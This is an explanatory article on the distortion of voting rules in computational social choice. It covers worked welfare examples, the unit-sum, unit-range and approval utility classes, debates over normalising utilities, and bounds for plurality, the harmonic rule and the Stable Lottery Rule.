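# Distortion of voting rules under approval, score and ranked ballots

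## What is distortion, and why does a ballot cause it?

Distortion measures how much a group can lose by making a decision from ballots that record only part of what its members want. The concept belongs to computational social choice, a field between economics and computer science that studies how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision. Distortion is the total benefit of the best available decision divided by the total benefit of the decision the group made, in the worst case consistent with the ballots. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 3 means the group may get only a third of the benefit it could have had.

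*Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, a survey by Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), gives an example in which half of n voters prefer a to b and the other half prefer b to a. Suppose a wins, but its supporters value each option at about 1/2, while b's supporters value b at 1 and a at 0. The total value of a is then about n/4, and that of b is about 3n/4, three times as much. Choosing b would be no safer, because the voters with strong preferences could just as well be a's supporters. This loss of value arises because a ranking records the order of a voter's preferences but not their strength, which no way of counting rankings can recover.

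### Voters, utilities and rules

The standard model has n voters and m alternatives, which may be candidates, public projects or meeting times. Each voter has a utility for each alternative, a non-negative number that measures how much the voter values it. A utility profile lists every voter's utilities. The utilitarian welfare of an alternative is the sum of all voters' utilities for it. If the utilities were known, we could add them up and choose the alternative with the highest welfare.

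Voters' utilities are usually not known. Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues point out in *Optimal Social Choice Functions* that people find it hard to attach exact numbers to options and much easier to compare two of them. So voters fill in a ballot instead. In most of this literature the ballot is a full ranking of the alternatives, but it could equally be a set of approved alternatives or a list of scores. A utility profile is consistent with a set of ballots if voters with those utilities could honestly have cast them. For rankings, this means that no voter places an alternative above one that the voter values more. A voter who values two alternatives equally may list them in either order. One ranking therefore fits a wide range of utilities, from near indifference to caring only about the top choice.

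A voting rule maps the ballots to an outcome. A deterministic rule picks one winner. A randomised rule outputs a lottery, which assigns a probability to each alternative. The welfare of a lottery is the average welfare of the alternatives, weighted by their probabilities. These probabilities can be taken literally or read as each alternative's share of a budget or a period of time.

Randomising can lower the distortion. In the balanced election above, a fair coin flip has an expected welfare of n/2 as long as each voter's utilities add up to 1. The better alternative can be worth at most 3n/4, so the coin flip has a distortion of 1.5 rather than 3. This guarantee holds only on average, and a single flip can still pick the worse alternative.

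### The definition

Distortion has three levels, each built on the one before.

For a given utility profile, the distortion of an outcome is the highest welfare any alternative achieves divided by the welfare of that outcome. The utilities are known, so this ratio involves no uncertainty.

For a given ballot profile (one complete set of ballots), the distortion of an outcome is the largest value this ratio takes over all utility profiles consistent with the ballots. A ballot format that reveals less leaves more utility profiles possible, so this largest value can be higher.

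For a voting rule, the distortion is the largest value over all ballot profiles with m alternatives and any number of voters. In symbols, if f is the rule, σ a ballot profile and u a utility profile,

distortion(f) = max over σ, then over u consistent with σ, of (best welfare under u) ÷ (welfare of f(σ) under u).

(Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, because the worst case may be approached but never reached.) The scale of utilities must also be limited, since otherwise one voter with enormous utilities could outweigh everybody else. In the rest of this section we make the usual assumption that each voter's utilities add up to 1.

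Results about voting rules usually give only the growth of distortion with m. O(m) means at most a constant times m, Ω(m) means at least a constant times m, and Θ(m) means both. A tilde over the symbol means the result also ignores logarithmic factors. According to the current bounds, as restated in *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026), the best possible growth for ranked ballots is Θ(m²) for deterministic rules and Θ(√m) for randomised ones.

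### A worked example with three voters

*Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the definition with three voters and three alternatives, here called a, b and c. The table gives the voters' rankings and two utility profiles, P and Q, both consistent with those rankings. Utilities appear in the order a, b, c.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
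|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | a, b, c | b, a, c | a, c, b |
| Utilities under P | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Utilities under Q | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

Take the lottery that gives a probability 1/2 and b and c probability 1/4 each. Under P the welfare of a is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 4/3, that of b is 1/3 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 7/6, and that of c is 1/6 + 0 + 1/3 = 1/2. The lottery's welfare is

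1/2 × 4/3 + 1/4 × 7/6 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 13/12.

The best alternative is a, so the distortion under P is (4/3) ÷ (13/12) = 16/13, about 1.23.

Under Q the three welfares are 5/6 for a, 11/6 for b and 1/3 for c. The lottery's welfare falls to

1/2 × 5/6 + 1/4 × 11/6 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 23/24.

Now b is best, and the distortion is (11/6) ÷ (23/24) = 44/23, about 1.91. The ballots are the same in both cases, so someone who saw only the rankings could not tell whether the lottery loses 19 or 48 per cent of the available welfare.

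To find the worst of the infinitely many consistent profiles, it is enough to check a short list. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any lottery and any rankings, there is a worst case in which each voter values their top r alternatives equally and the rest at zero, where r may differ from voter to voter. Every other set of utilities consistent with a voter's ranking is a weighted average of these extreme ones. Voter 1's utilities under P, for instance, mix (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) with weights 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The distortion exceeds a number d if some alternative's welfare minus d times the lottery's welfare can be positive. That expression is linear in each voter's utilities, so its maximum occurs at an extreme. With three voters and three possible values of r for each, there are 27 profiles to check. Q is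 the worst of them, so the lottery's distortion on these ballots is 44/23.

A better lottery exists, and the same list of profiles leads to it. Two of them matter:

- In R, voters 1 and 3 care only about a, and voter 2 is indifferent. The welfares of a, b and c are 7/3, 1/3 and 1/3.
- In S, voter 2 cares only about b, and voters 1 and 3 are indifferent. The welfares are 2/3, 5/3 and 2/3.

In neither profile is c worth more than b, so any probability on c does at least as well on b. Let p be the probability of a and 1 − p that of b. The distortion is then 7/(1 + 6p) under R and 5/(5 − 3p) under S. Raising p lowers the first ratio and raises the second, so the best compromise makes them equal:

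7(5 − 3p) = 5(1 + 6p), which gives p = 30/51 = 10/17.

Both ratios then equal 17/11, about 1.545, and none of the other 25 profiles gives a higher ratio. This is the optimum that Ebadian and colleagues report, with probabilities of about 0.588 for a, 0.412 for b and 0 for c, and a distortion of about 1.54.

A deterministic rule cannot compromise this way, because it must pick one winner. Picking a has distortion 5/2, because S might be the truth. Picking b has distortion 7, because R might be. Picking c has unbounded distortion, because all three voters might care only about their first choice. Even a, the best single winner, has higher distortion than either lottery, including the 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 one that wasted a quarter of its probability on c.

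### Where the idea came from

Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006) introduced distortion in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*, with software in mind. Autonomous programs that must agree on an action typically assign an exact utility to every option, but a conventional election uses only each program's ordering of the options. Caragiannis and Procaccia later described a trade-off in which voting greatly reduces how much the programs must communicate but may elect an alternative worse than the best one. Because a designer controls such programs, Caragiannis and Procaccia also asked how each program should translate its utilities into a vote so that a simple rule would have low distortion.

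In 2012 Boutilier and colleagues took voters' rankings as given and designed the rule, since their voters may be people, who rank alternatives in order of utility. They also moved from deterministic to randomised rules. Deterministic rules do badly without strong assumptions, and Procaccia and Rosenschein had avoided this by assuming that an alternative's position in a voter's ranking fixes its utility. Boutilier and colleagues assumed only that each voter's utilities add up to 1. They showed how to compute the lottery with the lowest distortion for any given set of rankings in polynomial time, which means the running time grows at most as a fixed power of the input size. Their method is a linear program, an optimisation with a linear objective and linear constraints. The 2026 work on computing distortion gives a smaller program, whose size grows with n times m rather than n times m².

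Earlier work fixed the ballot and compared rules. In *Preference Elicitation For Participatory Budgeting*, Benadè, Procaccia and colleagues compared ballot formats instead. Participatory budgeting lets residents vote on how to spend public money, and cities use many different ballots for it. The paper assigns each format the distortion of the best randomised rule that uses it. If that distortion is high, the cause is what the ballot asks, since no better way of counting the votes would lower it. Rey and Maly (2023), in *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting*, accordingly describe distortion as a measure of how much useful information a format gives someone who wants to maximise total welfare.

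When each voter's utilities add up to 1, every ballot format has distortion at most m, because a rule can ignore the ballots and pick an alternative uniformly at random. This gives expected welfare n/m, and no alternative can have welfare above n. A format whose distortion grows in proportion to m is therefore, up to a constant factor, no better than using no ballots.

The knapsack vote, a format in use, does that badly. It asks each resident for their favourite set of projects within the budget. If every project costs the whole budget, each resident can name only one. Suppose the voters split into m equal groups, each naming a different project. Any lottery gives some project z a probability of at most 1/m. The voters who named z may value nothing else, and all the others may value z as much as their own favourite, at 1/2 each. Then z is worth more than n/2 and every other project at most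 about n/m, so the distortion is at least m/6. On a ranked ballot, the same voters would have placed z first or second, and a rule could have used that information.

### What the measure takes for granted

Adding utilities across voters assumes that a utility of 1/2 means the same for one person as for another. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that their approach requires numerical utilities to exist, comparisons between people to make sense, and the sum to be the right goal, and that none of these assumptions holds in every setting. Classical expected utility theory can derive a person's utilities from their choices between gambles, but it offers little basis for comparing those numbers with someone else's. Making each voter's utilities add up to 1 gives all voters equal weight, but this is a convention and does not measure whether they care equally.

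The definition also assumes that ballots are honest and accurate, because it considers only utilities consistent with them. Rey and Maly object that some voters can gain by misreporting under almost every rule they survey, and that even a sincere voter may be unable to produce a ballot that captures their preferences. If the true utilities are inconsistent with the ballots, the bound does not cover them.

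The most consequential assumption is that distortion measures the worst case. The resulting guarantee requires no guess about how utilities are distributed, but judging rules this way can favour odd ones. Plurality elects the alternative with the most first places, while the Borda count gives an alternative m − 1 points for each first place, m − 2 for each second place, and so on. When each voter's utilities add up to 1, plurality has the best distortion of any deterministic rule, and Borda's is unbounded. But Boutilier and colleagues proved that if each utility is drawn independently and uniformly from an interval, Borda maximises expected welfare among all rules. They call the worst-case model the least practical of the three they study.

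Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, trace part of the conflict to the assumption that rankings follow utilities exactly. In their model, voters sometimes misorder alternatives, more often when the utilities are close. Distortion is still measured in the worst case over utilities, but Borda's has a bound that does not depend on the number of alternatives, while plurality's can grow with that number when the noise is low. A distortion figure is therefore a guarantee under a particular model of voters, and a different model can change which of two rules has the lower distortion.

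## Are unit-sum, unit-range and approval kinds of ballot or assumptions about voters?

Unit-sum, unit-range and approval can be either. In most theorems about distortion, each is a utility class, which is an assumption about the scale and shape of voters' hidden utilities, and the ballot is a ranking. But the same words also describe ballots. Voters divide a fixed number of points among the alternatives on a unit-sum ballot, score each one from 0 to 1 on a unit-range ballot, and tick those they approve of on an approval ballot.

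Results about voters' utilities are easy to mistake for results about ballots. In 2024 Ebadian and colleagues proved that a randomised rule can achieve distortion Θ(√m) for approval utilities, meaning that voters' hidden utilities are all 0 or 1, but the voters in the theorem submit full rankings. The paper's example is a vote on how to divide a budget. A project leader ranks the possible divisions by how much money each gives the leader's project. A division is worth 1 to the leader if it gives enough to deliver the project and 0 if it doesn't. The leader may not know at the time of the vote how much is enough, and could then submit a ranking but not an accurate approval ballot.

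With score ballots, unit-range can be both a ballot format and an assumption about voters. In *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2018) set each voter's utility at 0 for the least preferred alternative and 1 for the most preferred, then treat a rule that takes these utilities as input as an election with score ballots. Range voting elects the alternative with the highest total score, so with honest voters it maximises welfare and has distortion 1. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen acknowledge that range voting may not require voters to calibrate their scores this way, but argue that an instruction to score from 0 to 1 makes no sense without some calibration. A score ballot therefore needs a scale, just as hidden utilities do, and the two scales may differ.

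### How the classes fit together

Four classes recur in the literature:

- Unit-sum utilities add up to 1 for each voter.
- Unit-range utilities have a highest value of 1 for each voter.
- Approval utilities are all 0 or 1, with at least one 1 for each voter.
- Balanced utilities never exceed 1, and each voter's total is at least 1.

Every approval utility function is also unit-range, because its highest value is 1. Every unit-range function is balanced, because a single utility of 1 makes the total at least 1. Every unit-sum function is balanced too, because non-negative numbers that add up to 1 can each be at most 1. Unit-sum and unit-range overlap only for voters who value one alternative at 1 and the rest at 0. Alipour and Goyal use an even wider class that allows any utilities between 0 and 1, even if all of a voter's utilities are close to 0.

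Because of these inclusions, a guarantee for a class also holds for every class inside it, and a bad example in a class is also a bad example for every class that contains it. Ebadian and colleagues introduced the balanced class in 2024 and proved their √m guarantee for it, so the guarantee also holds for the other three classes.

Definitions of unit-range vary. The 2024 paper requires only a highest utility of 1, whereas the 2026 paper by Ebadian and colleagues also requires a lowest utility of 0. The 2026 paper describes unit-sum as the most widely used normalisation.

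When voters submit rankings, unit-range and approval utilities have the same worst cases. For example, utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0.2 for a voter's first, second and third choices are a weighted average of the approval utilities (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), with weights 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Any unit-range function can be written as such an average, so the worst case always occurs at approval utilities, and the lottery with the lowest distortion for unit-range also has the lowest for approval. The worst unit-sum utilities, described in the previous section, have the same shape, except that each of a voter's top r alternatives is worth 1/r rather than 1, so a voter who likes many alternatives adds less to the welfare of each.

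That difference changes which outcome is best for given ballots. In the three-voter election of the previous section, the best lottery under unit-sum utilities elects candidate a with probability 10/17 and has distortion 17/11, about 1.55. Under unit-range utilities, the best lottery elects a with probability 2/3 and has distortion 9/7, about 1.29.

The assumed class of utilities can also change how fast a rule's distortion grows with the number of candidates. With n voters and m candidates, the plurality winner has at least n/m first places. Anshelevich and colleagues explain that under unit-sum a first choice is worth at least 1/m, so the winner's welfare is at least n/m² and the distortion is at most m². Under unit-range a first choice is worth 1, so the same argument bounds the distortion by m.

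### Why voters need a common scale

Without any restriction on utilities, every deterministic rule that uses only rankings has unbounded distortion. In *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting*, Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023) take an evenly split election like the one in the previous section, but let a's supporters value a at 1, b's supporters value b at 100, and everyone value the other alternative at 0. If a wins, the loss is a factor of 100 rather than 3, and raising the value b's supporters place on b makes the factor arbitrarily large.

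A uniform lottery still limits the loss to a factor of m, since it gives the best alternative probability 1/m. No rule based on rankings can guarantee a smaller loss. If voters form m equal groups with different first choices, as in the knapsack example, any lottery gives some alternative z a probability of at most 1/m. If the voters who rank z first value only z, and nobody else cares about the outcome, then z is worth at least m times as much as the lottery. Ebadian and colleagues, who state the result as Θ(m), call this case degenerate and conclude that rankings then provide no significant information about total welfare.

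More detailed preferences do not solve the problem if each voter reports them on a personal scale. The voters in these m groups could score their favourites 1 and everything else 0, and the scores would still not show which group cares. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) describes a similar difficulty in a model that represents voters and candidates as lists of numbers. Without limits on both lists, one candidate can have unbounded welfare even though n − 1 voters rank another candidate higher. Actual utilities include the scale. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) adds questions about utilities to a ranking, and its guarantees for questions that ask for a value need no normalisation.

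The table shows ballots as rows and utility classes as columns. "One winner" means a deterministic rule, and "lottery" means a randomised one. Unit-range here requires only that a voter's highest utility is 1. A dash marks a pair that the theorems behind the table do not cover.

| Ballot | Unit-sum | Unit-range | Approval | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, lottery | Θ(m) | Θ(m) | Θ(m) | Θ(m) |
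| Ranking, one winner | Θ(m²) | at most m | at most m | unbounded |
| Ranking, lottery | Θ(√m) | Θ(√m) | Θ(√m) | Θ(m) |
| Ranking, strategyproof lottery | Θ(√(m log m)) | Θ(m^(2/3)) | Θ(m^(2/3)) | Θ(m) |
| First t places only, lottery | Θ(max(m/t, √m)) | – | – | Θ(m) |
| Ranking plus O(log² m) utilities per voter, one winner | constant | constant | constant | constant |
| Threshold approval, lottery | O(log² m) | – | – | – |
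| Any ballot of about m/d³ bits, lottery | about d | – | – | – |
| Ticked set, no stated threshold | depends on where voters draw the line | depends on where voters draw the line | 1 | – |
| Honest scores in proportion to utilities | 1 | 1 | 1 | Θ(m) |

Under a strategyproof rule, no voter can raise their expected utility by misreporting. The class matters for such rules because the best possible distortion grows faster under unit-range than under unit-sum. The row for partial rankings uses a bound that Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah (2023), in *Best of Both Distortion Worlds*, credit to Borodin and colleagues. Benadè and colleagues proved the threshold bound for participatory budgeting. Mandal and colleagues proved the bound on bits, which ignores logarithmic factors. The table omits some formats, such as rankings on which voters also indicate intensity. *Metric Distortion with Preference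 Intensities* (2026) studies these, but it models preferences as distances, so none of the four columns applies.

### Is a common scale justified?

Unit-sum can be treated as part of the objective rather than as an assumption that each voter's utilities really add up to 1. Gkatzelis and colleagues point out that assuming unit-sum utilities is equivalent to allowing any utilities and then dividing each voter's by their total before adding them up. The question is then whether this normalised sum is worth maximising.

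Aziz's *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* collects the reasons for normalising utilities. Normalising stops the result from depending on arbitrary units. It resembles giving everyone one vote, since otherwise the outcome favours whoever has the largest numbers. It also stops voters from gaining influence by multiplying all their numbers, although they can still misreport in other ways. Aziz adds a reason described as "self-serving", which is that researchers could prove few useful bounds without normalisation.

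Aziz adds a defence that does not compare utilities between people. If a rule has distortion d under normalised utilities, no other outcome can give every voter at least d times as much utility as the chosen outcome and some voter more than that. Such an outcome would have more than d times the total welfare of the chosen one, contradicting the bound. Multiplying a voter's utilities by a positive constant does not affect that voter's comparison between outcomes, so the guarantee holds even without normalisation.

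This answers the objection that a distortion bound is meaningless unless the normalisation is true, but the guarantee is weak. A dictatorship that always elects the same voter's unique favourite satisfies it with d = 1, because no other outcome gives that voter as much. The guarantee therefore provides little reason to prefer a rule with low distortion.

Economists have argued about the 0-to-1 scale for much longer, under the name relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, showed that the only rule satisfying weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for social choice is to put each person's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and add them. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, derive the same rule from the condition that if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength between two lotteries, and everyone else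 is indifferent, society should be indifferent too.

Karni and Weymark's conclusion depends on a measure of preference strength that already puts everyone's best outcome at 1 and worst at 0. They value a lottery by finding the mixture of a person's best and worst outcomes that the person considers equally good, and taking the probability of the best outcome in that mixture. The strength of a preference between two lotteries is the difference between their values. Karni and Weymark say that using this measure to compare people is a normative judgement, and that it treats people as equally capable of well-being even if they are not. The derivation gives someone who rejects the measure no reason to accept the conclusion.

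The main objection is that stakes differ between voters. Flanigan and colleagues give the example of a decision that affects a minority far more than the majority, and doubt that anyone can rule this out in real elections. Instead of normalising, they bound distortion by assuming that voters give some weight to the common good. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, cite an example from Luce and Raiffa in which a rich person and a poor person face small gambles over one dollar. The scale gives both people's best outcomes equal value, although a dollar may matter much more to the poor person. Defenders reply that they treat the outcomes as equal for fairness and do not claim that people enjoy them equally.

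### Unit-sum and unit-range can elect different winners

Even if we agree to normalise, we still have to choose a scale. Suppose two voters value only a, while three voters value b and c equally and place no value on a.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-range total | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Unit-sum total | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The unit-range totals elect b or c, and the unit-sum totals elect a, although the voters' relative preferences are the same in both rows. Under unit-sum, each of the three voters who like two alternatives must split a single unit between the two.

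If c withdraws, those three voters put their whole unit on b, which then beats a by 3 to 2 on either scale. So under unit-sum, adding a near-copy of the winner can make it lose. Unit-range avoids this problem but not the broader one Arrow raised, that a new option can change someone's best or worst outcome and so rescale everything else. Suppose a beats b by three supporters to two, and then three new alternatives are added. Each supporter of a values a different one of them ten times as much as a, and nobody else values it. On the unit-range scale, a's total falls to 0.3, each new alternative gets 1, and b wins with 2.

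In 1970 Amartya Sen used a similar comparison against the claim that the 0-to-1 scale is uniquely fair. Sen argued that setting everyone's worst alternative at 0 and the sum of their utilities at 1 is just as symmetric. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* examines which scale gives everyone equal influence. It is mainly about how to weigh moral theories against each other, but the mathematics is the same. Sen's scale favours preferences with a few outstanding options over preferences with a few terrible ones, even though one pattern is the other upside down. The 0-to-1 scale treats those two alike, but it favours preferences that put almost every option near the top or the bottom over preferences that put most options in the middle. The paper tentatively recommends giving everyone's utilities the same variance instead. Unit-sum and unit-range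 thus favour different voters, and a bound proved under either one depends on that choice.

### What a score ballot loses on the wrong scale

Electing the candidate with the highest total score has distortion 1 if voters score honestly on the same scale as the welfare objective, but the welfare loss can be large if the scales differ.

Suppose first that both scales only divide. Unit-range divides a voter's utilities by the highest one, and unit-sum divides them by their total. Let T be the sum of a voter's unit-range utilities. One of them is 1 and none is larger, so T lies between 1 and m. The unit-sum utilities are the unit-range ones divided by T. Adding over voters, write R(x) for the unit-range total of alternative x and S(x) for its unit-sum total. Then

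S(x) ≤ R(x) ≤ m × S(x).

If the ballots are unit-range and the objective is unit-sum, the winner w has the highest R, so for every x

S(x) ≤ R(x) ≤ R(w) ≤ m × S(w).

If the ballots are unit-sum and the objective is unit-range, the winner has the highest S, so

R(x) ≤ m × S(x) ≤ m × S(w) ≤ m × R(w).

The loss is at most a factor of m in both directions.

A larger version of the five-voter example comes close to this limit. Let k voters value only a, and q voters value the other m − 1 alternatives equally and a at 0. Then a totals k under both unit-range and unit-sum, while each of the others totals q under unit-range and q/(m − 1) under unit-sum.

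- With unit-range ballots and q = k + 1, a loses by one vote. Under the unit-sum objective, a was worth (m − 1) × k/(k + 1) times as much as the winner.
- With unit-sum ballots and q = k(m − 1) − 1, a narrowly wins. Under the unit-range objective, each other alternative was worth m − 1 − 1/k times as much as a.

Both ratios approach m − 1 as k grows. With ten alternatives and k = 100, they are about 8.91 and 8.99. The five-voter example has m = 3 and k = 2, where q is 3 in both directions and the losses are 4/3 and 3/2.

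Scores proportional to utilities contain all the information needed to rescale them, so the ballots do not cause this loss. The vote counter can divide each score by the ballot's total, or by its highest score, before adding. This is why the last row of the table has distortion 1 for all three normalised classes.

Subtraction, by contrast, destroys information. Suppose voters must also score their worst alternative at 0. A voter who is almost indifferent can then submit the same scores as one with intense preferences. Let k voters value only a, while k + 1 voters value everything almost equally, with b slightly ahead and the rest tied. On the ballots, b wins by k + 1 to k. Under the unit-sum objective, b is worth about (k + 1)/m and a about k + (k + 1)/m, so the ratio of a's welfare to b's approaches m + 1 as k grows.

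The distortion is at most m + 1. Let R(x) now be the total score of x on these ballots, S(x) its unit-sum welfare as before, and L the sum of the voters' lowest unit-sum utilities. A score of 1 stands for a utility between 1/m and 1, so S(w) is at least R(w)/m. S(w) is also at least L, and S(x) is at most R(x) + L. Since R(x) ≤ R(w), we have S(x) ≤ m × S(w) + S(w) = (m + 1) × S(w).

In the opposite case, voters submit unit-sum scores but the objective scales each voter's values to run from 0 for the worst alternative to 1 for the best. Adding up the ballots without converting them can then have unbounded distortion. One voter who values only a can outweigh any number of voters who rank b first and a last, provided their preferences are weak enough. The objective would count each of those voters as a full point for b and none for a. Here, though, the counter can avoid the problem by subtracting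 each voter's lowest score and rescaling so that the highest is 1 before adding.

No such conversion can restore the information voters removed by setting their worst alternative at 0. With two alternatives, every such ballot gives 1 to one and 0 to the other unless the voter is exactly indifferent, so it contains no more information than a ranking. In the evenly split election of the previous section, a single winner could still have only a third of the welfare of the alternative that lost.

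## How much welfare can be lost with ranked ballots?

With two alternatives, a single winner chosen from rankings can have only a third of the loser's welfare. The worst case gets worse as the number of alternatives grows, at a rate that depends on the utility class and on whether the rule can use a lottery.

### Plurality and the limit for a single winner

Plurality uses only each voter's first choice. Its distortion under unit-sum utilities is at most m², because at least n/m voters rank the winner first and each of them has utility at least 1/m for it.

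A more careful count gives the exact figure. Let w be the winner, p its share of the first places, and x any other alternative. The ratio between x and w is largest if the voters who rank w first are indifferent, which gives both alternatives 1/m from each of them. The remaining voters may value w at 0. Among them, x gets at most 1 from each voter who ranks it first and at most 1/2 from each of the others. Since x has no more first places than w, these voters give x at most n/2 in total. So x is worth at most n/2 + np/m when w is worth np/m, and the loss is at most a factor of

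1 + m/(2p).

The smallest possible p is 1/m, which gives m²/2 + 1. The distortion reaches this value when all alternatives have the same number of first places and every voter who does not rank x first ranks it second. For two and three alternatives the formula gives 3 and 5.5, the same numbers that the 2026 paper by Ebadian and colleagues reports from a computer search.

The version with p is more useful for judging a particular election. A plurality winner with 40 per cent of the first places among five alternatives loses at most a factor of 7.25, compared with 13.5 in the worst case. Small electorates also limit the loss, because the winner has at least one of the n first places. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* accordingly gives plurality's distortion as Θ(min(n, m) × m). If five people choose among 100 alternatives, the formula above gives at most 251, compared with 5,001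 in the worst case.

No deterministic rule improves on the m² growth, even with full rankings. Anshelevich and colleagues illustrate the proof with an election in which m − 2 alternatives share the first places equally. Take m to be even. Half of the m − 2 groups rank x second, and the other half rank y second. The rule has two kinds of winner available:

- If it elects x or y, all voters may care only about their first choice. The winner is then worth 0 and the distortion is unbounded.
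- If it elects a first choice c whose supporters rank x second, those supporters may be indifferent, so that c is worth n/(m(m − 2)). The n/2 voters who rank y second may value y and their own first choice at 1/2 each. Then y is worth more than n/4.

The distortion is therefore more than m(m − 2)/4. With ten alternatives, every deterministic rule has distortion above 20, and plurality has distortion 51. For large m, plurality's distortion is at most about twice the best possible.

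Gkatzelis and colleagues therefore conclude that, for a single winner, ballots that name only a first choice achieve the best growth rate, and asking for later choices can improve only the constant. Some rules that use the whole ranking do far worse, because they can elect an alternative that nobody ranks first. Copeland's rule, for example, elects the alternative that wins the most head-to-head majority contests. Suppose three or more equal groups of voters have different first choices and the same second choice, c. Only a rival's own supporters prefer it to c, so c wins every contest. Copeland's rule then elects c even if it is worth nothing to anyone, so the rule's distortion is unbounded.

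### A single winner under unit-range and approval utilities

Under unit-range utilities, each voter's first choice has utility 1, so the best alternative has at most 1/p times the welfare of a plurality winner with a share p of the first places. For a winner with 40 per cent, that is 2.5 times. Since p is at least 1/m, plurality's distortion is at most m. It equals m when every alternative has n/m first places, x is first or second on every ballot, each voter gives utility 1 to x and their first choice and 0 to the rest, and x loses the tie. Then x has total utility n and the winner has n/m.

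The same growth is unavoidable for any deterministic rule. Divide the voters into m − 1 equal groups with different first choices, and let everyone rank the remaining alternative c second. In 2024 Ebadian and colleagues used these rankings to study the welfare of the worst-off voter, but they also settle this question:

- If the rule elects c, every voter may approve only their first choice, and c is worth 0.
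- If the rule elects any other alternative, every voter may approve their top two. Then c is worth n, the winner is worth n/(m − 1), and the ratio is m − 1.

The lowest possible distortion for a single winner is between m − 1 and m, or Θ(m), for approval utilities. The same bounds hold for unit-range utilities, because their worst case is always an approval profile.

The difference between unit-range and unit-sum comes from indifferent voters. An indifferent voter has utility 1 for each alternative under unit-range but only 1/m under unit-sum, so a winner whose supporters are indifferent has very little welfare under unit-sum.

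### Lotteries and the harmonic rule

The simplest lottery based on rankings is random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and elects that voter's first choice. Gkatzelis and colleagues list its unit-sum distortion as Θ(m√m), which is worse than the distortion of m from picking an alternative uniformly at random. Random dictatorship can do badly when voters like many alternatives that nobody ranks first. Such a voter may value their first choice at only about 1/m, and if it wins with probability about 1/m, the lottery is worth only about 1/m² to them. A uniform lottery is worth exactly 1/m to every unit-sum voter.

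Random dictatorship has distortion Θ(m) under unit-range utilities. If each alternative a has a share p(a) of the first places, the lottery's expected welfare is at least n times the sum of the squares of these shares. That sum is at least 1/m, and no alternative has welfare above n, so the distortion is at most m. The election with a common second choice c shows that a distortion of m − 1 is possible.

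Boutilier and colleagues combined the two ideas in what later papers call the harmonic rule. Each voter gives 1 point to their first choice, 1/2 to their second, 1/3 to their third, and so on. With probability 1/2 the rule picks an alternative uniformly at random, and with probability 1/2 it picks one with probability proportional to its points. Each voter hands out H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m points, which is roughly the natural logarithm of m, so an alternative with h points wins with probability

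1/(2m) + h/(2nH).

Under unit-sum utilities, the alternative in position r on a ballot is worth at most 1/r to that voter, because the r − 1 alternatives above it are worth at least as much. An alternative's welfare is therefore at most its points. Let a be the best alternative and h its points.

- The rule elects a with probability at least h/(2nH), so the distortion is at most 2nH/h.
- The uniform half alone gives welfare n/(2m), and a is worth at most h, so the distortion is also at most 2mh/n.

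The product of these two bounds is 4mH for every h, so the smaller one is at most 2√(mH). This gives an O(√(m log m)) bound, which Ebadian and colleagues confirm is tight.

The argument fails for unit-range utilities, because a voter can put a in tenth place and still value it at 1, so an alternative's welfare can exceed its points. In 2024 Ebadian and colleagues showed that the resulting loss is limited, because a voter who approves a in tenth place must also approve nine others, which raises the welfare of the uniform half. Let R be the total number of approvals by all voters, and y the number of voters who approve a. The points satisfy h ≥ y²/R, by the inequality between arithmetic and harmonic means. The uniform half has welfare R/(2m), so the distortion is at most 2my/R ≤ 2m√(h/R) ≤ 2m√(h/n), where the last step uses R ≥ n. Balancing this against the bound 2nH/h shows that the distortion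 is at most 2H^(1/3)m^(2/3), which is O(m^(2/3) log^(1/3) m).

This rate is also tight. In the paper's bad example with 1,000 alternatives, about a fifth of the voters approve five alternatives each and rank *a* fifth. The other voters approve only their first choice and rank *a* last. Alternative *a* then gives more than 100 times as much welfare as any other, but the harmonic rule elects it less than 1 per cent of the time.

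The harmonic rule is strategyproof, which limits how well it can do under unit-range. *Distortion in Online Voting* proves that the rule keeps its O(√(m log m)) bound when alternatives arrive one at a time and the group must decide immediately whether to switch to the new one. The bound holds because a new alternative never raises the probability that the rule picks an existing one. Deterministic rules have distortion of order m × n in this setting.

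### The Stable Lottery Rule

Boutilier and colleagues also designed a more complicated rule with unit-sum distortion O(√m log* m), where log* m is the number of times the logarithm must be applied to m to reach 1 or less. Although log* m is at most 5 for any realistic m, no one knew whether a rule could achieve O(√m) until Ebadian and colleagues introduced the Stable Lottery Rule, whose distortion is at most 2√m.

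The rule draws up shortlists of alternatives, called committees, even though only one alternative wins. If a rule gives little probability to the alternatives a large group ranks highly, it can lose much welfare, because that group may care strongly while everyone else is indifferent. A representative shortlist prevents this.

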